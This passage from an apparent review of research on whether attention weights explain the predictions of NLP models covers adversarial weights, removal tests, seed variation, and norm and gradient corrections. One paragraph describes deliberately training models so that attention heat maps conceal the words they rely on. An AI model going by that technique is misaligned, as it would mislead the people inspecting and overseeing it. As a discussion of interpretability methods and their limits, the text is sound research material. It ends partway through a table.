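The search needs a measure of how far apart two sets of weights are, and Jain and Wallace used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For weights $\alpha$ and $\tilde\alpha$ with average $m = (\alpha + \tilde\alpha)/2$, it is

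$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \alpha_j \ln\frac{\alpha_j}{m_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \tilde\alpha_j \ln\frac{\tilde\alpha_j}{m_j}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical, and it cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, however long the text is. It reaches $\ln 2$ when no word has positive weight in both sets, because $m_j$ is then half of whichever of $\alpha_j$ and $\tilde\alpha_j$ is positive, and every logarithm equals $\ln 2$.

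For the original weights $\hat\alpha$ and output $\hat y$, the search looks for $k$ alternatives that solve this problem:

$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)})$$

$$\text{subject to } \; \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha^{(i)}), \hat y\big) \le \epsilon \; \text{ for every } i$$

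The first sum is larger when the alternative weights are far from the original, and the second is larger when the alternatives also differ from each other. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities. With two labels, it equals the change in either label's probability. Jain and Wallace set the limit $\epsilon$ at 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice, they replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it.

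For many texts, the search found alternatives with a divergence close to 0.69, so nearly all the attention had moved to other words while the prediction stayed the same. A high weight on one word in the original made such alternatives only slightly harder to find. Positive predictions in the diabetes task were again the exception, with low divergences.

The film example shows why the encoder matters here too. With no mixing, the weights 0.416, 0 and 0.584 on "the", "plot" and "drags" give exactly the same output as the original 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. "Drags" still has the most weight, and the divergence is only 0.14, the largest possible without changing the output. When the encoder has spread the effect of "drags", all the weight can move to "the" with a change in probability of less than 0.01, and the divergence is 0.54.

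### The argument from alternative weights

Jain and Wallace conclude that if other attention weights would have given the same prediction, nobody can claim the model made it because it attended to certain words. By the same argument, an out-of-domain model's wrong answer may be compatible with many different lists of three most-attended words, and the answer itself would give no reason to suspect the words on the trained model's list rather than those on another.

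Brunner and colleagues proved a version of the argument for transformers. The output of an attention head is a weighted sum of vectors, and in BERT these vectors effectively have 64 dimensions. If a text has more positions than that, some vectors are combinations of others, so some changes to the weights leave the output the same. The new weights must still add up to 1, which removes one degree of freedom. They must also not be negative, but the softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough change keeps them all positive. In texts with more than 65 positions, infinitely many sets of attention weights therefore give the same output.

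The proof guarantees that alternatives exist, but not that they differ much from the original. It also applies only to long inputs. Most FEVER claims need a single sentence of evidence, which usually has fewer words than a word vector has dimensions, so exact alternatives should be rare there. Approximate alternatives, like those that Jain and Wallace found, do not require long inputs.

Brunner and colleagues remove the ambiguity by subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, though what remains can include negative numbers. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, which makes the weights unique again and keeps them a probability distribution. Neither correction addresses the mixing of words in the encoder.

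The main weakness of the argument is that researchers chose the alternative weights, whereas a model computes its weights from its input. Jain and Wallace concede that their adversarial weights may be very unlikely under the trained attention module, a point Wiegreffe and Pinter stressed in their reply. Recent papers sometimes overlook this. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats the experiments as proof that several attention patterns can implement the same computation. The experiments show only that the output layer can give much the same prediction when researchers substitute different weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws the safer conclusion that the output does not uniquely identify the attention weights.

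Jain and Wallace mention a second weakness. A text can contain several good reasons for the same answer, and different weights may pick out different ones. In one of their examples, the question is where Sandra is, and the story consists of "John travelled to the garden" and "Sandra travelled to the garden". The alternative weights changed the output by only 0.003. Since both sentences contain the answer, a model could read "garden" from either one. Jain and Wallace think a model should highlight every plausible reason in such cases, but they accept that others may be satisfied with one sufficient reason.

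More direct evidence comes from models that learned different weights in training. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets of several types. A natural method for this task is to keep track of the most recent bracket that is still open. But the attention weights of two-layer models with an accuracy of at least 97% typically did not point to that bracket, and models trained in the standard way ended up with attention patterns very different from one another.

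Wen and colleagues also worked out why this is possible. A matching pair of brackets has no effect on what may come next, so the contributions of the two brackets must cancel out. They proved that a simplified two-layer transformer in which these contributions cancel can predict perfectly even with uniform attention, provided the layers after the attention are powerful enough.

This result strengthens the doubt about comparing the attention of two separately trained models. Bracket strings are far simpler than claims and evidence, so the size of the effect in fact verification is unknown. A developer can also deliberately train a model so that its attention weights misrepresent which parts of the input it uses.

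### Removing weights at the attention layer

Working independently, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, gave attention an easier test. They ignored whether a weight belongs to the word it labels and asked only whether it reflects the importance of the vector it multiplies. The test sets some of the weights to 0, rescales the others so that they add up to 1, and runs the final classification layer again, but not the encoder. If $R$ is the set of removed positions, the new weights are

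$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i} \; \text{ for } j \notin R, \qquad \alpha'_j = 0 \; \text{ for } j \in R$$

Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink toward zero in a way it never did in training, and the model's output might change because of that shrinkage instead.

Serrano and Smith trained 24 models on four datasets. The models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Half of the models had a single attention layer over all the words. The other half applied attention first to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences. Each half included models with a recurrent encoder, models with a convolutional encoder (which mixes each word only with its close neighbors) and models with no encoder. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer.

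The results for single weights partly support attention as an explanation. In the vast majority of cases, removing the highest weight changed the output more than removing a random one. When removing the random weight had the larger effect, the two weights were usually almost equal. But even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

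Removing the highest weight seldom changed the model's decision. The table gives the percentage of test documents for which it did, in the models with a single attention layer. The percentages were calculated from Serrano and Smith's full published results.

| Encoder | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.3% | 14.6% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Convolutional | 7.2% | 17.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% |
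| None | 6.5% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 15.5% |

Removing a random weight changed the decision in only 0.2% to 4.1% of cases, so the highest weight carries some information. In models that applied attention to sentences and used the recurrent encoder, removing the top sentence changed between 9.2% and 14.4% of decisions. Serrano and Smith found these rates surprisingly low, since these models typically attend to ten or fewer sentences.

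A low rate does not by itself show that attention picks the wrong words. A question about sports may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, in which case no single removal will change the answer. Likewise, if removing a suspect word leaves the wrong answer in place, the word may be irrelevant or one of several that each suffice to mislead the model.

To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed attention weights one after another until the model's decision changed. If the weights are removed in order of importance, this should take few removals. They compared the order given by attention with a random order and an order based on gradients, which measure how fast the probability of the model's chosen label rises with each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the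 test documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

One likely reason is that gradients have a sign. In the film example, the gradient order is "drags", "the", "plot", because more weight on "plot" would make the negative label less likely. Attention ranks "plot" second. In a long document, a tester who follows attention would remove words that oppose the decision, and each such removal makes the decision harder to change.

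Under every ranking, it often took many removals to change the decision. For some models, the typical document lost nearly all its weights first. In many cases, the decision held without the few highly weighted words. A list of three words per example would leave out most of what the model relied on in those cases, even if all three were relevant.

However, the gradient order was not better at finding the single most important item. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the top item by gradient changed fewer decisions than removing the top item by attention. On IMDB, with a recurrent encoder and one attention layer, removing the top item changed 11.0% of decisions when ranked by gradient and 14.6% when ranked by attention. This favors the search for suspect words, which uses only the top of the ranking. Scaled attention, the product of the weight and its gradient, changed more decisions than attention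 alone in all 24 models.

The encoder again made a large difference. Decisions changed after fewer removals with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one, and after far fewer with no encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention performed at least as well as gradients. This is the most favorable result for basic decomposable attention, although part of each evidence word's influence in that model bypasses the weights.

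Serrano and Smith call attention a noisy predictor of importance and advise against treating it as a justification for a decision. They limit this conclusion to text classification and to one form of attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* likewise notes that the 2019 debate relied largely on encoder models that classify text.

### Later tests on transformers

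Evidence from sentence pairs came much later. In *Reading Why*, Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) trained a small transformer on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that justify each label. Both sentences go into the model together, so words in one can attend to words in the other. They deleted the word that received the most attention on average, which is close to how the search for suspect words ranks words.

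They also deleted each word in turn to find out how often any single deletion would change the answer, a figure that Serrano and Smith did not have. At least one single-word deletion changed the answer for 55% of the 1,000 test pairs. Deleting the most attended word changed it for 34%, and deleting a random word changed it for 5% to 6%. So in about three out of five pairs where deleting one word could change the answer, deleting the most attended word did.

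The gradient-based measure multiplies each word's vector by its gradient. In this model, deleting the word it ranked highest changed only 14% of the answers, fewer than half as many as deleting the word with the most attention. This weakens the first test by Jain and Wallace as evidence about transformers, because low agreement between attention and gradients may mean that the gradients are wrong.

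Tongloy and colleagues found that attention matched human judgment better than it explained the model. The most attended words had an overlap of 0.54 with the words people highlighted, compared with 0.50 for the words whose deletion mattered most and 0.35 for chance. Picking the last words of the text scored higher than either, at 0.59. A list of suspect words that looks reasonable to a reader is therefore weak evidence that the model used them.

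Larger language models add the problem of combining the attention weights of many heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, 2025) measured how much less likely a model's response became when they removed the parts of the prompt that an attribution method ranked highest. Averaging the attention weights over all heads worked quite poorly for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. When the model correctly gave the shortest field goal in a football report as 21 yards, the highest average fell on a seemingly arbitrary part of the text. Some heads did attend to the field goal distances, so averaging hid information present in the weights.

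## The case that attention can be an explanation under some conditions

Jain and Wallace had found that very different attention weights could leave a prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this finding does not rule out attention as an explanation. They found Jain and Wallace's comparisons of attention with gradients and leave-one-out convincing, but disputed the argument from alternative weights.

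A model's attention weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace disconnected the weights from that component and searched for new ones separately for each text. No trained model had produced the new weights, so they do not show that a model could attend that way and still predict as well. The search also had a great deal of freedom, since for an average IMDB review it could adjust 179 weights, one per word, to match the single number that a two-label classifier outputs.

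Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides an explanation, though not the only one, and that a second set of weights with the same output does not make the first set false. Jain and Wallace can answer that a reader still cannot say the model made its prediction because of the highlighted words. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly agree, writing that attention does not reveal how the inputs led to the output if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction. For them, the open question is whether trained models can do this, and how easily.

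They proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent models that sort single texts into two classes, using six of Jain and Wallace's datasets.

### Uniform weights

The simplest test is to retrain the model with the same weight on every word. If the model does just as well, it does not need attention, and experiments that alter its attention weights provide little evidence about attention in models that do need it. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

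| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (chronic or acute) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Sentences from reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the last two datasets from their later tests and kept SST as a borderline case, arguing that attention does not explain a model's decisions if the model doesn't need it.

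This weakens one of the most striking results against attention, the near-zero agreement with gradients on the hockey and baseball posts. But a heat map of such a model's attention is just as misleading whether or not the model needed attention. Passing the test is also an easily checked precondition for a diagnosis. If the copy of a fact-checking model trained on FNC did equally well on FNC with uniform weights, there would be little reason to read anything into its most attended words.

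### Variation between random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of each model from different random seeds, which determine a model's starting values, among other things. They measured how much the attention weights for each text varied across the copies. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied widely on the records of patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for this group look less remarkable.

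The result helps defend attention against Jain and Wallace, but it is a problem for anyone who compares two separately trained models, because the differences may come from the random seed rather than the domain.

Other researchers have found the same instability. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that the attention of recurrent and convolutional models was extremely unstable on some datasets, especially the diabetes records. *SEAT* (2022) reports large differences between seeds for some texts even on SST, so a dataset that gave stable weights in one study may not do so in another. The scale of the starting values can matter too. When Tutek and Šnajder trained models with dot-product attention, the default starting values always led to uniform weights, and the weights became informative only when they drew the starting values from a standard normal distribution.

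A comparison of domains therefore needs several copies of each model. Let $d(M, M')$ be the average number of words in model $M$'s top three that are not in the top three of model $M'$. For an out-of-domain and an in-domain copy, this is the number of suspect words per example. The part that the change of domain can account for is roughly

$$d(\text{out}, \text{in}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[d(\text{in}, \text{in}') + d(\text{out}, \text{out}')\big]$$

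where $\text{in}'$ and $\text{out}'$ are further copies trained on the same data from other seeds. Suppose that copies from different domains disagree on 1.4 of their three words and copies from the same domain disagree on 1.0. Then the domain accounts for only 0.4 words per example, and most of the suspect words would have appeared without it. Suntwal and colleagues describe one copy per domain and no such correction.

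The diabetes result also suggests that attention is likely to be noisiest when a model finds no decisive evidence. A model that finds no sign of diabetes has no particular word to attend to, so its weights can fall almost anywhere. The label "not enough info" is similar, since it usually means the evidence contains nothing decisive. Since this label dominated the FNC-trained copy's training data, it probably accounts for many of that copy's errors on FEVER. If the two cases are alike, the copy's attention is least reproducible on the errors being diagnosed.

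### Frozen weights in a simpler model

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler classifier that transforms each word's vector separately, without using the neighboring words. They gave it fixed attention weights from various sources and trained the rest of the classifier. If a recurrent model's attention weights are arbitrary, they should not help the simpler classifier.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
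|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simpler model performed better with the recurrent model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the recurrent model's weights capture some measure of word importance that does not depend on the model.

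That conclusion is more about the task than about the recurrent model. The weights might point to informative words even if the recurrent model decides from context that its encoder has already spread over the whole text. The weights may also carry some of that context, since the recurrent model computed them after reading the whole text. A critic can therefore accept all the results in the table and still deny that the weights explain the recurrent model's predictions.

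The design could still help with out-of-domain errors by separating two causes that can't be distinguished from a list of suspect words. An investigator could train a simple model on FEVER with frozen attention weights from the FNC-trained copy. If it did nearly as well as a simple model given the FEVER-trained copy's weights, the FNC-trained copy must have attended to usable words but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. If it did much worse, the attention would be the more likely cause.

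### Training a whole model to attend differently

The last test answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own complaint about the alternative weights. Instead of searching for weights text by text, they trained a new model $a$ to match the predictions of the original model $b$ while attending to different words. For each text, training minimizes

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

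TVD is the change in the predicted probabilities, as before. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of weights is from another, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes the two sets further apart. A single set of parameters now has to work for every text.

The table shows the best-scoring models whose weights differed from the original by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of at least 0.4, where the maximum is 0.69.

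| Dataset | F1, original model | F1, new model | Average change in prediction (TVD) | Divergence of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

So there are whole models that predict equally well with quite different attention, as Jain and Wallace had suspected. Wiegreffe and Pinter maintain that the text-by-text search exaggerated how easily such models arise. For a review containing "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", that search moved all the attention weight to one arbitrary word, while the trained model kept weights above 0.1 on several words.

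How much F1 falls as the attention weights diverge further from the originals depends on the dataset. On the diabetes records, a divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690, below the score with uniform weights. On IMDB, a divergence of 0.615 did not lower F1, and at 0.691, practically the maximum divergence, F1 was still 0.888.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the new models' weights as the frozen weights in the third test (the last row of the earlier table). On SST and IMDB, these weights did worse than uniform ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a model learns which words are useful through ordinary training, and that a model forced to attend elsewhere loses that information. Anemia is the exception. They attribute this to its mostly positive examples and a few telltale words, which kept the new weights closer to the original ones.

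The IMDB result also gives the critics one of their best arguments, that a model can be accurate without having informative attention weights. The model whose weights scored only 0.700 in the simpler classifier scored 0.905 itself. It classified reviews as well as the original model did, but its attention weights favored words that were little help in classifying them.

Tutek and Šnajder doubt that the test can show much. A model trained to copy another model's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which pushes it toward the same patterns in the data and so toward similar attention. The test may therefore understate how different the attention could be. They add that nobody can tell whether a very different set of weights is a reasonable alternative or a misleading one without knowing which words are relevant to each text.

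Developers can also deliberately train a model so that its attention weights hide which words it uses. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models on gender-biased data and penalized attention to words such as pronouns. The models kept using those words, but the heat maps no longer showed it. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so the experiment is a warning more about models from untrusted developers than about Suntwal and colleagues' two copies.

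### One input text or two

Wiegreffe and Pinter left tasks with two input texts for later work. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that these tasks explain why researchers had reached opposite conclusions. When a model reads a single text, the score of each word depends only on its own vector $h_j$ and on parameters that stay the same for every text. When it reads two, the score also depends on a vector $q$ that summarizes the other text:

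$$e_j = a(h_j) \quad \text{(one text)} \qquad\qquad e_j = a(q, h_j) \quad \text{(two texts)}$$

Vashishth and colleagues say that when the input is a single text, attention is merely a gate that lets some vectors through more than others. With two texts, a word's weight can reflect how it relates to the other text. In the evidence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island", the word "oldest" matters to a claim about the island's age but not to one about its location. Only a model whose weights depend on the claim can weight "oldest" differently for the two claims.

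They tested the idea by retraining models with uniform attention weights and by shuffling the weights of trained models. The table gives some of the results in percentage points of accuracy.

| Task | Input texts | Accuracy | Change with uniform weights | Change after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 1 | 90.7 | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| News topics (AG News) | 1 | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
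| Business reviews (Yelp) | 1 | 66.7 | −0.5 | −7.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2 | 75.7 | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 2 | 61.1 | −26.6 | −27.6 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 2 | 63.4 | −30.8 | −54.8 |

Vashishth and colleagues also removed the word with the highest attention weight and compared the effect with that of removing a random word. On tasks with one input text, the difference was small even when the two weights were far apart. On tasks with two input texts, and in translation, it was substantial. From this they argue that attention agrees with measures of importance on tasks of the second kind and in translation.

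They then asked people whether the three words with the most attention, the same number Suntwal and colleagues used, were relevant to the prediction. On IMDB, the model was right 91% of the time with its own weights and 84% with shuffled ones, although people found the top words relevant in only 12% of the shuffled cases. On questions about simple stories, shuffling cut accuracy from 98% to 24%.

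These results support using attention in fact-checking, which always involves two texts, a claim and some evidence. With uniform weights, the decomposable attention model would compare every word with the same average of the other text, so it could no longer match "largest" with "oldest". Its weights therefore probably matter to its predictions, which can't be said of the weights in many one-text classifiers.

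The size of the drops is misleading, however. With uniform weights, accuracy on SNLI fell to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. In the models that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of one text's vectors, so the other text can influence the answer only through the weights. Uniform weights remove that influence, and a model with access to only one sentence of a pair can hardly do better than guess. The drop shows that the weights carry indispensable information, but not that the highest weight falls on the decisive word. In decomposable attention, the claim also reaches the classifier through its own sum, so the same drop need not occur.

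Jain and Wallace's figures do not show the same divide. With recurrent encoders, attention agreed with gradients about as well on SNLI as on IMDB, and it agreed with leave-one-out somewhat better on SNLI than on IMDB. On the CNN questions, however, both kinds of agreement were among the weakest.

The gate argument is also weaker than it seems, because a filter that blocks a word still helps explain why that word had no effect. Vashishth and colleagues found that altering the attention weights inside transformers hurt performance on single-text tasks too, because each word in a transformer has its own query.

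### Tying hidden states to their words

If mixing words in the encoder is what makes attention uninformative, a developer can try to limit the mixing. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the vectors under the attention layer are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each of the $m$ vectors and the mean of them all:

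$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(h_i, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j$$

A conicity of 1 means that all the vectors point the same way, so their weighted average points that way too, whatever the weights. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 for ordinary recurrent models. On the diabetes records it was 0.61, compared with 0.02 for vectors with random directions.

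Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. One removes from each new vector its component along the sum of the earlier vectors. The other, called diversity training, adds conicity to the training loss. On IMDB, diversity training lowered conicity from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell more on the CNN questions, from 63.1% to 58.2%.

After this training, shuffling the weights changed the output much more, and removing fewer of the highly weighted vectors was enough to change a decision. The correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews, and by about 65% on average across the datasets. On SNLI, the task closest to fact verification, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51. People preferred the new heat maps on all four datasets that Mohankumar and colleagues asked them about, but the preference was weakest on SNLI,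 at 62%.

Tutek and Šnajder took a more direct route and penalized the distance between the hidden state $h_t$ and the vector $e_t$ of the word it belongs to:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The effect is easiest to see in the prediction each hidden state would give if it had all the attention. In an ordinary model trained on AG News, the average probability of these single-word predictions was 0.887, so almost any word could have produced the answer on its own. With tying, it was 0.615, because the predictions from neutral words stayed close to uniform.

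Tying made the predictions depend more on the weights. On IMDB, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points in the ordinary model and by 43.3 points in the tied one. Before shuffling, the two models had similar scores of 88.3 and 87.1. Simply attaching each word's vector to its hidden state had little effect, as shuffling then lowered F1 by 14.0 points. Tying helped less in deeper networks. With three recurrent layers, shuffling lowered the tied model's F1 on IMDB by 21.3 points.

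Tutek and Šnajder do not regard their method as sufficient. If a prediction changes when the weights change, the attention layer matters, but a high weight could still be on the wrong word. Tying also requires retraining, so the resulting weights explain a new model, not the one that made the mistakes. The basic decomposable attention model does not need tying, since it never mixes the words before attending to them.

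### How strict the standard should be

Jacovi and Goldberg trace some of the disagreement to different assumptions about what makes an explanation faithful, so it would remain even if everyone accepted the same experiments. Jain and Wallace rely mainly on the assumption that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so its explanations in those cases should be similar too. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, two models with identical predictions but different attention are enough to show that attention is unfaithful, and their own adversarial models come close to providing such a pair.

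Jacovi and Goldberg consider disproof by counterexample too easy. An explanation simplifies what the model did, so it must leave something out, and the omission will always matter on some input. A search for counterexamples would therefore reject every method of explanation. For this reason, they prefer to judge faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes-or-no question.

Tutek and Šnajder cite Cynthia Rudin's stricter view that if even a small fraction of a model's explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the others. They partly share this worry, because a single bad explanation can do harm when someone bases a decision on it. They also cite Zachary Lipton, who would tolerate a model's mistakes on cases that people get wrong too.

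Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the explanation's purpose. In a later article for general readers, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they imagine a system that forecasts rain because it believes the god of thunder is angry. That explanation convinces nobody, but the system's designer needs it. A designer looking for the cause of errors likewise needs faithful explanations, and their own results are least reassuring about attention for this purpose. They wrote in 2019 that the existence of adversarial weights should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

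If faithfulness is a matter of degree, it is still unclear how much is enough. Jacovi and Goldberg leave formal measures to future research, and Bibal and colleagues still considered how to evaluate faithfulness an open question in 2022. Their survey reports that Neely and colleagues compared attention with several other explanation methods, on tasks with one text and with two, and found only slight agreement among any of them. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion, although Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted it from Jain and Wallace. If they are right, the correlations between attention and other methods, whether low or high, are weaker evidence for or against attention as an explanation.

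Bibal and colleagues also point out that most contributors choose their own one or two tasks and use different models, so the results are hard to combine. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

### Whether a diagnosis needs less

A lower standard might be enough for finding the cause of errors, because a list of suspect words only has to suggest what to test next, and a wrong suggestion wastes some time. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) accepts that attention weights can reveal a problem if the model attends to the wrong parts of the data, provided that someone knows which parts are wrong. Serrano and Smith's results also support this use, since removing the highest weight nearly always had more effect than removing a random one.

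The condition is hard to meet when comparing two copies of the model, because nobody marked the right words. The FEVER-trained copy is used in place of such markings, but it may itself rely on shortcuts.

A model can also fail without any visible change in its attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined what happens when an instruction tells a language model not to use a certain word. Among the cases where the model had the strongest tendency to use the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it did not. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases.

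In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova also ask why anyone should settle for a rough guide when other methods exist. Bibal and colleagues answer that models learn attention weights anyway, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations. For a diagnosis, using the weights saves little computation, because the models are already available and computing a gradient takes one more pass.

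Averaging a rough measure over many examples removes random errors but not systematic ones. Suntwal and colleagues counted suspect words over a whole dataset, but Mohankumar and colleagues found that attention can systematically favor certain types of word. In their ordinary recurrent model for Yelp reviews, punctuation received 28.6% of the attention although it made up 11.0% of the text. After diversity training, its share was 3.1%, and accuracy had changed by 0.2 points. In sentiment tasks, the same training raised the attention to adjectives by about half. A count of attended words by part of speech can thus change drastically between two models that do a task about equally well, and such a count led Suntwal and colleagues to focus on nouns.

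## The case for correcting attention weights or replacing them

The Yelp model that gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation probably did not base 28.6% of its decision on punctuation. An attention layer multiplies each weight by a vector, and a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. Some researchers therefore keep the weights but correct them for what they leave out, such as vector length. Others think that finding out which words mattered requires a method built to measure that.

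### The length of the vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head as a sum in which each term has two factors, the weight $\alpha_j$ and the vector $f(x_j)$ that the head makes from input $j$. They measure an input's contribution by the length (norm) of the whole term:

$$y = \sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j), \qquad \lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_j \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

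Suppose a head reads only the word "drags" and a full stop.

| Input | Weight | Vector | Length of vector | Weighted vector | Length of weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.8 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| drags | 0.2 | (−4, 3) | 5 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 |

The full stop has four times the weight of "drags" but adds less than half as much to the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. BERT gave large weights to commas, full stops and the separator that marks the end of each paragraph, but these inputs contributed little. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two factors largely cancelled out. Vector length also correlated with how rare a word is (0.75), while weight hardly did (0.06). BERT thus plays down common words mostly by giving them short vectors,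 which a heat map of weights does not show.

They also tested the correction on a German–English translation system. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. The corrected scores are therefore more plausible, but this test doesn't measure whether they are more faithful.

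The same correction would apply to the search for suspect words, because Suntwal and colleagues' totals ignore the evidence words' vectors. Multiplying each total by the length of the word's vector can change the top three words. In the Kauai example, the FNC-trained copy gave "Island" a total of 1.30 and "oldest" 0.60. If that copy's vector for "Island" were less than 46% as long as its other vectors, "oldest" would replace "Island" in the top three. The two copies would then have the same top three words, so the example would yield no suspect word.

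The length of a weighted vector still does not show which way it pushes the prediction. In the film review, the weighted vectors of "the", "plot" and "drags" have lengths of 0.09, 0.35 and 2.00. Measured by length, "plot" counts as a moderate contributor to the negative prediction, although it pushed against it.

### Weights that have no effect

Brunner and colleagues correct the weights for a different reason, which is that many sets of weights can give the same output when the text is long. They subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention.

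Suppose a head's vectors are single numbers, and three positions have the values 1, 3 and 2 and the weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The output is then 2.0. A change to the weights leaves the output the same only if it is perpendicular to (1, 3, 2). Subtracting the part of the weights that is perpendicular to (1, 3, 2) leaves a multiple of (1, 3, 2), with weights of 0.14, 0.43 and 0.29, which also gives 2.0. The correction moves the highest weight from the third position to the second, and the effective weights add up to 0.86 instead of 1.

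In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. The correction removed the peak of attention to the separator token in the middle layers, which agrees with the analysis of vector lengths.

Brunner and colleagues' definition may exaggerate the ambiguity of attention weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition that a head must be able to produce the alternative weights through its own computation, which can only reduce the number of alternatives. The condition also partly answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no model computed.

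For a BERT model, the correction would rarely matter on FEVER's short evidence, but much of the raw attention on FNC's long articles could be irrelevant to the output.

### The gradient's sign

Scaled attention multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight:

$$s_j = \alpha_j \, \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \alpha_j}$$

The gradient is positive for words that support the prediction and negative for words that oppose it. These are the figures for the film review, where the predicted label is negative:

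| Word | Attention weight | Gradient | Scaled attention | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
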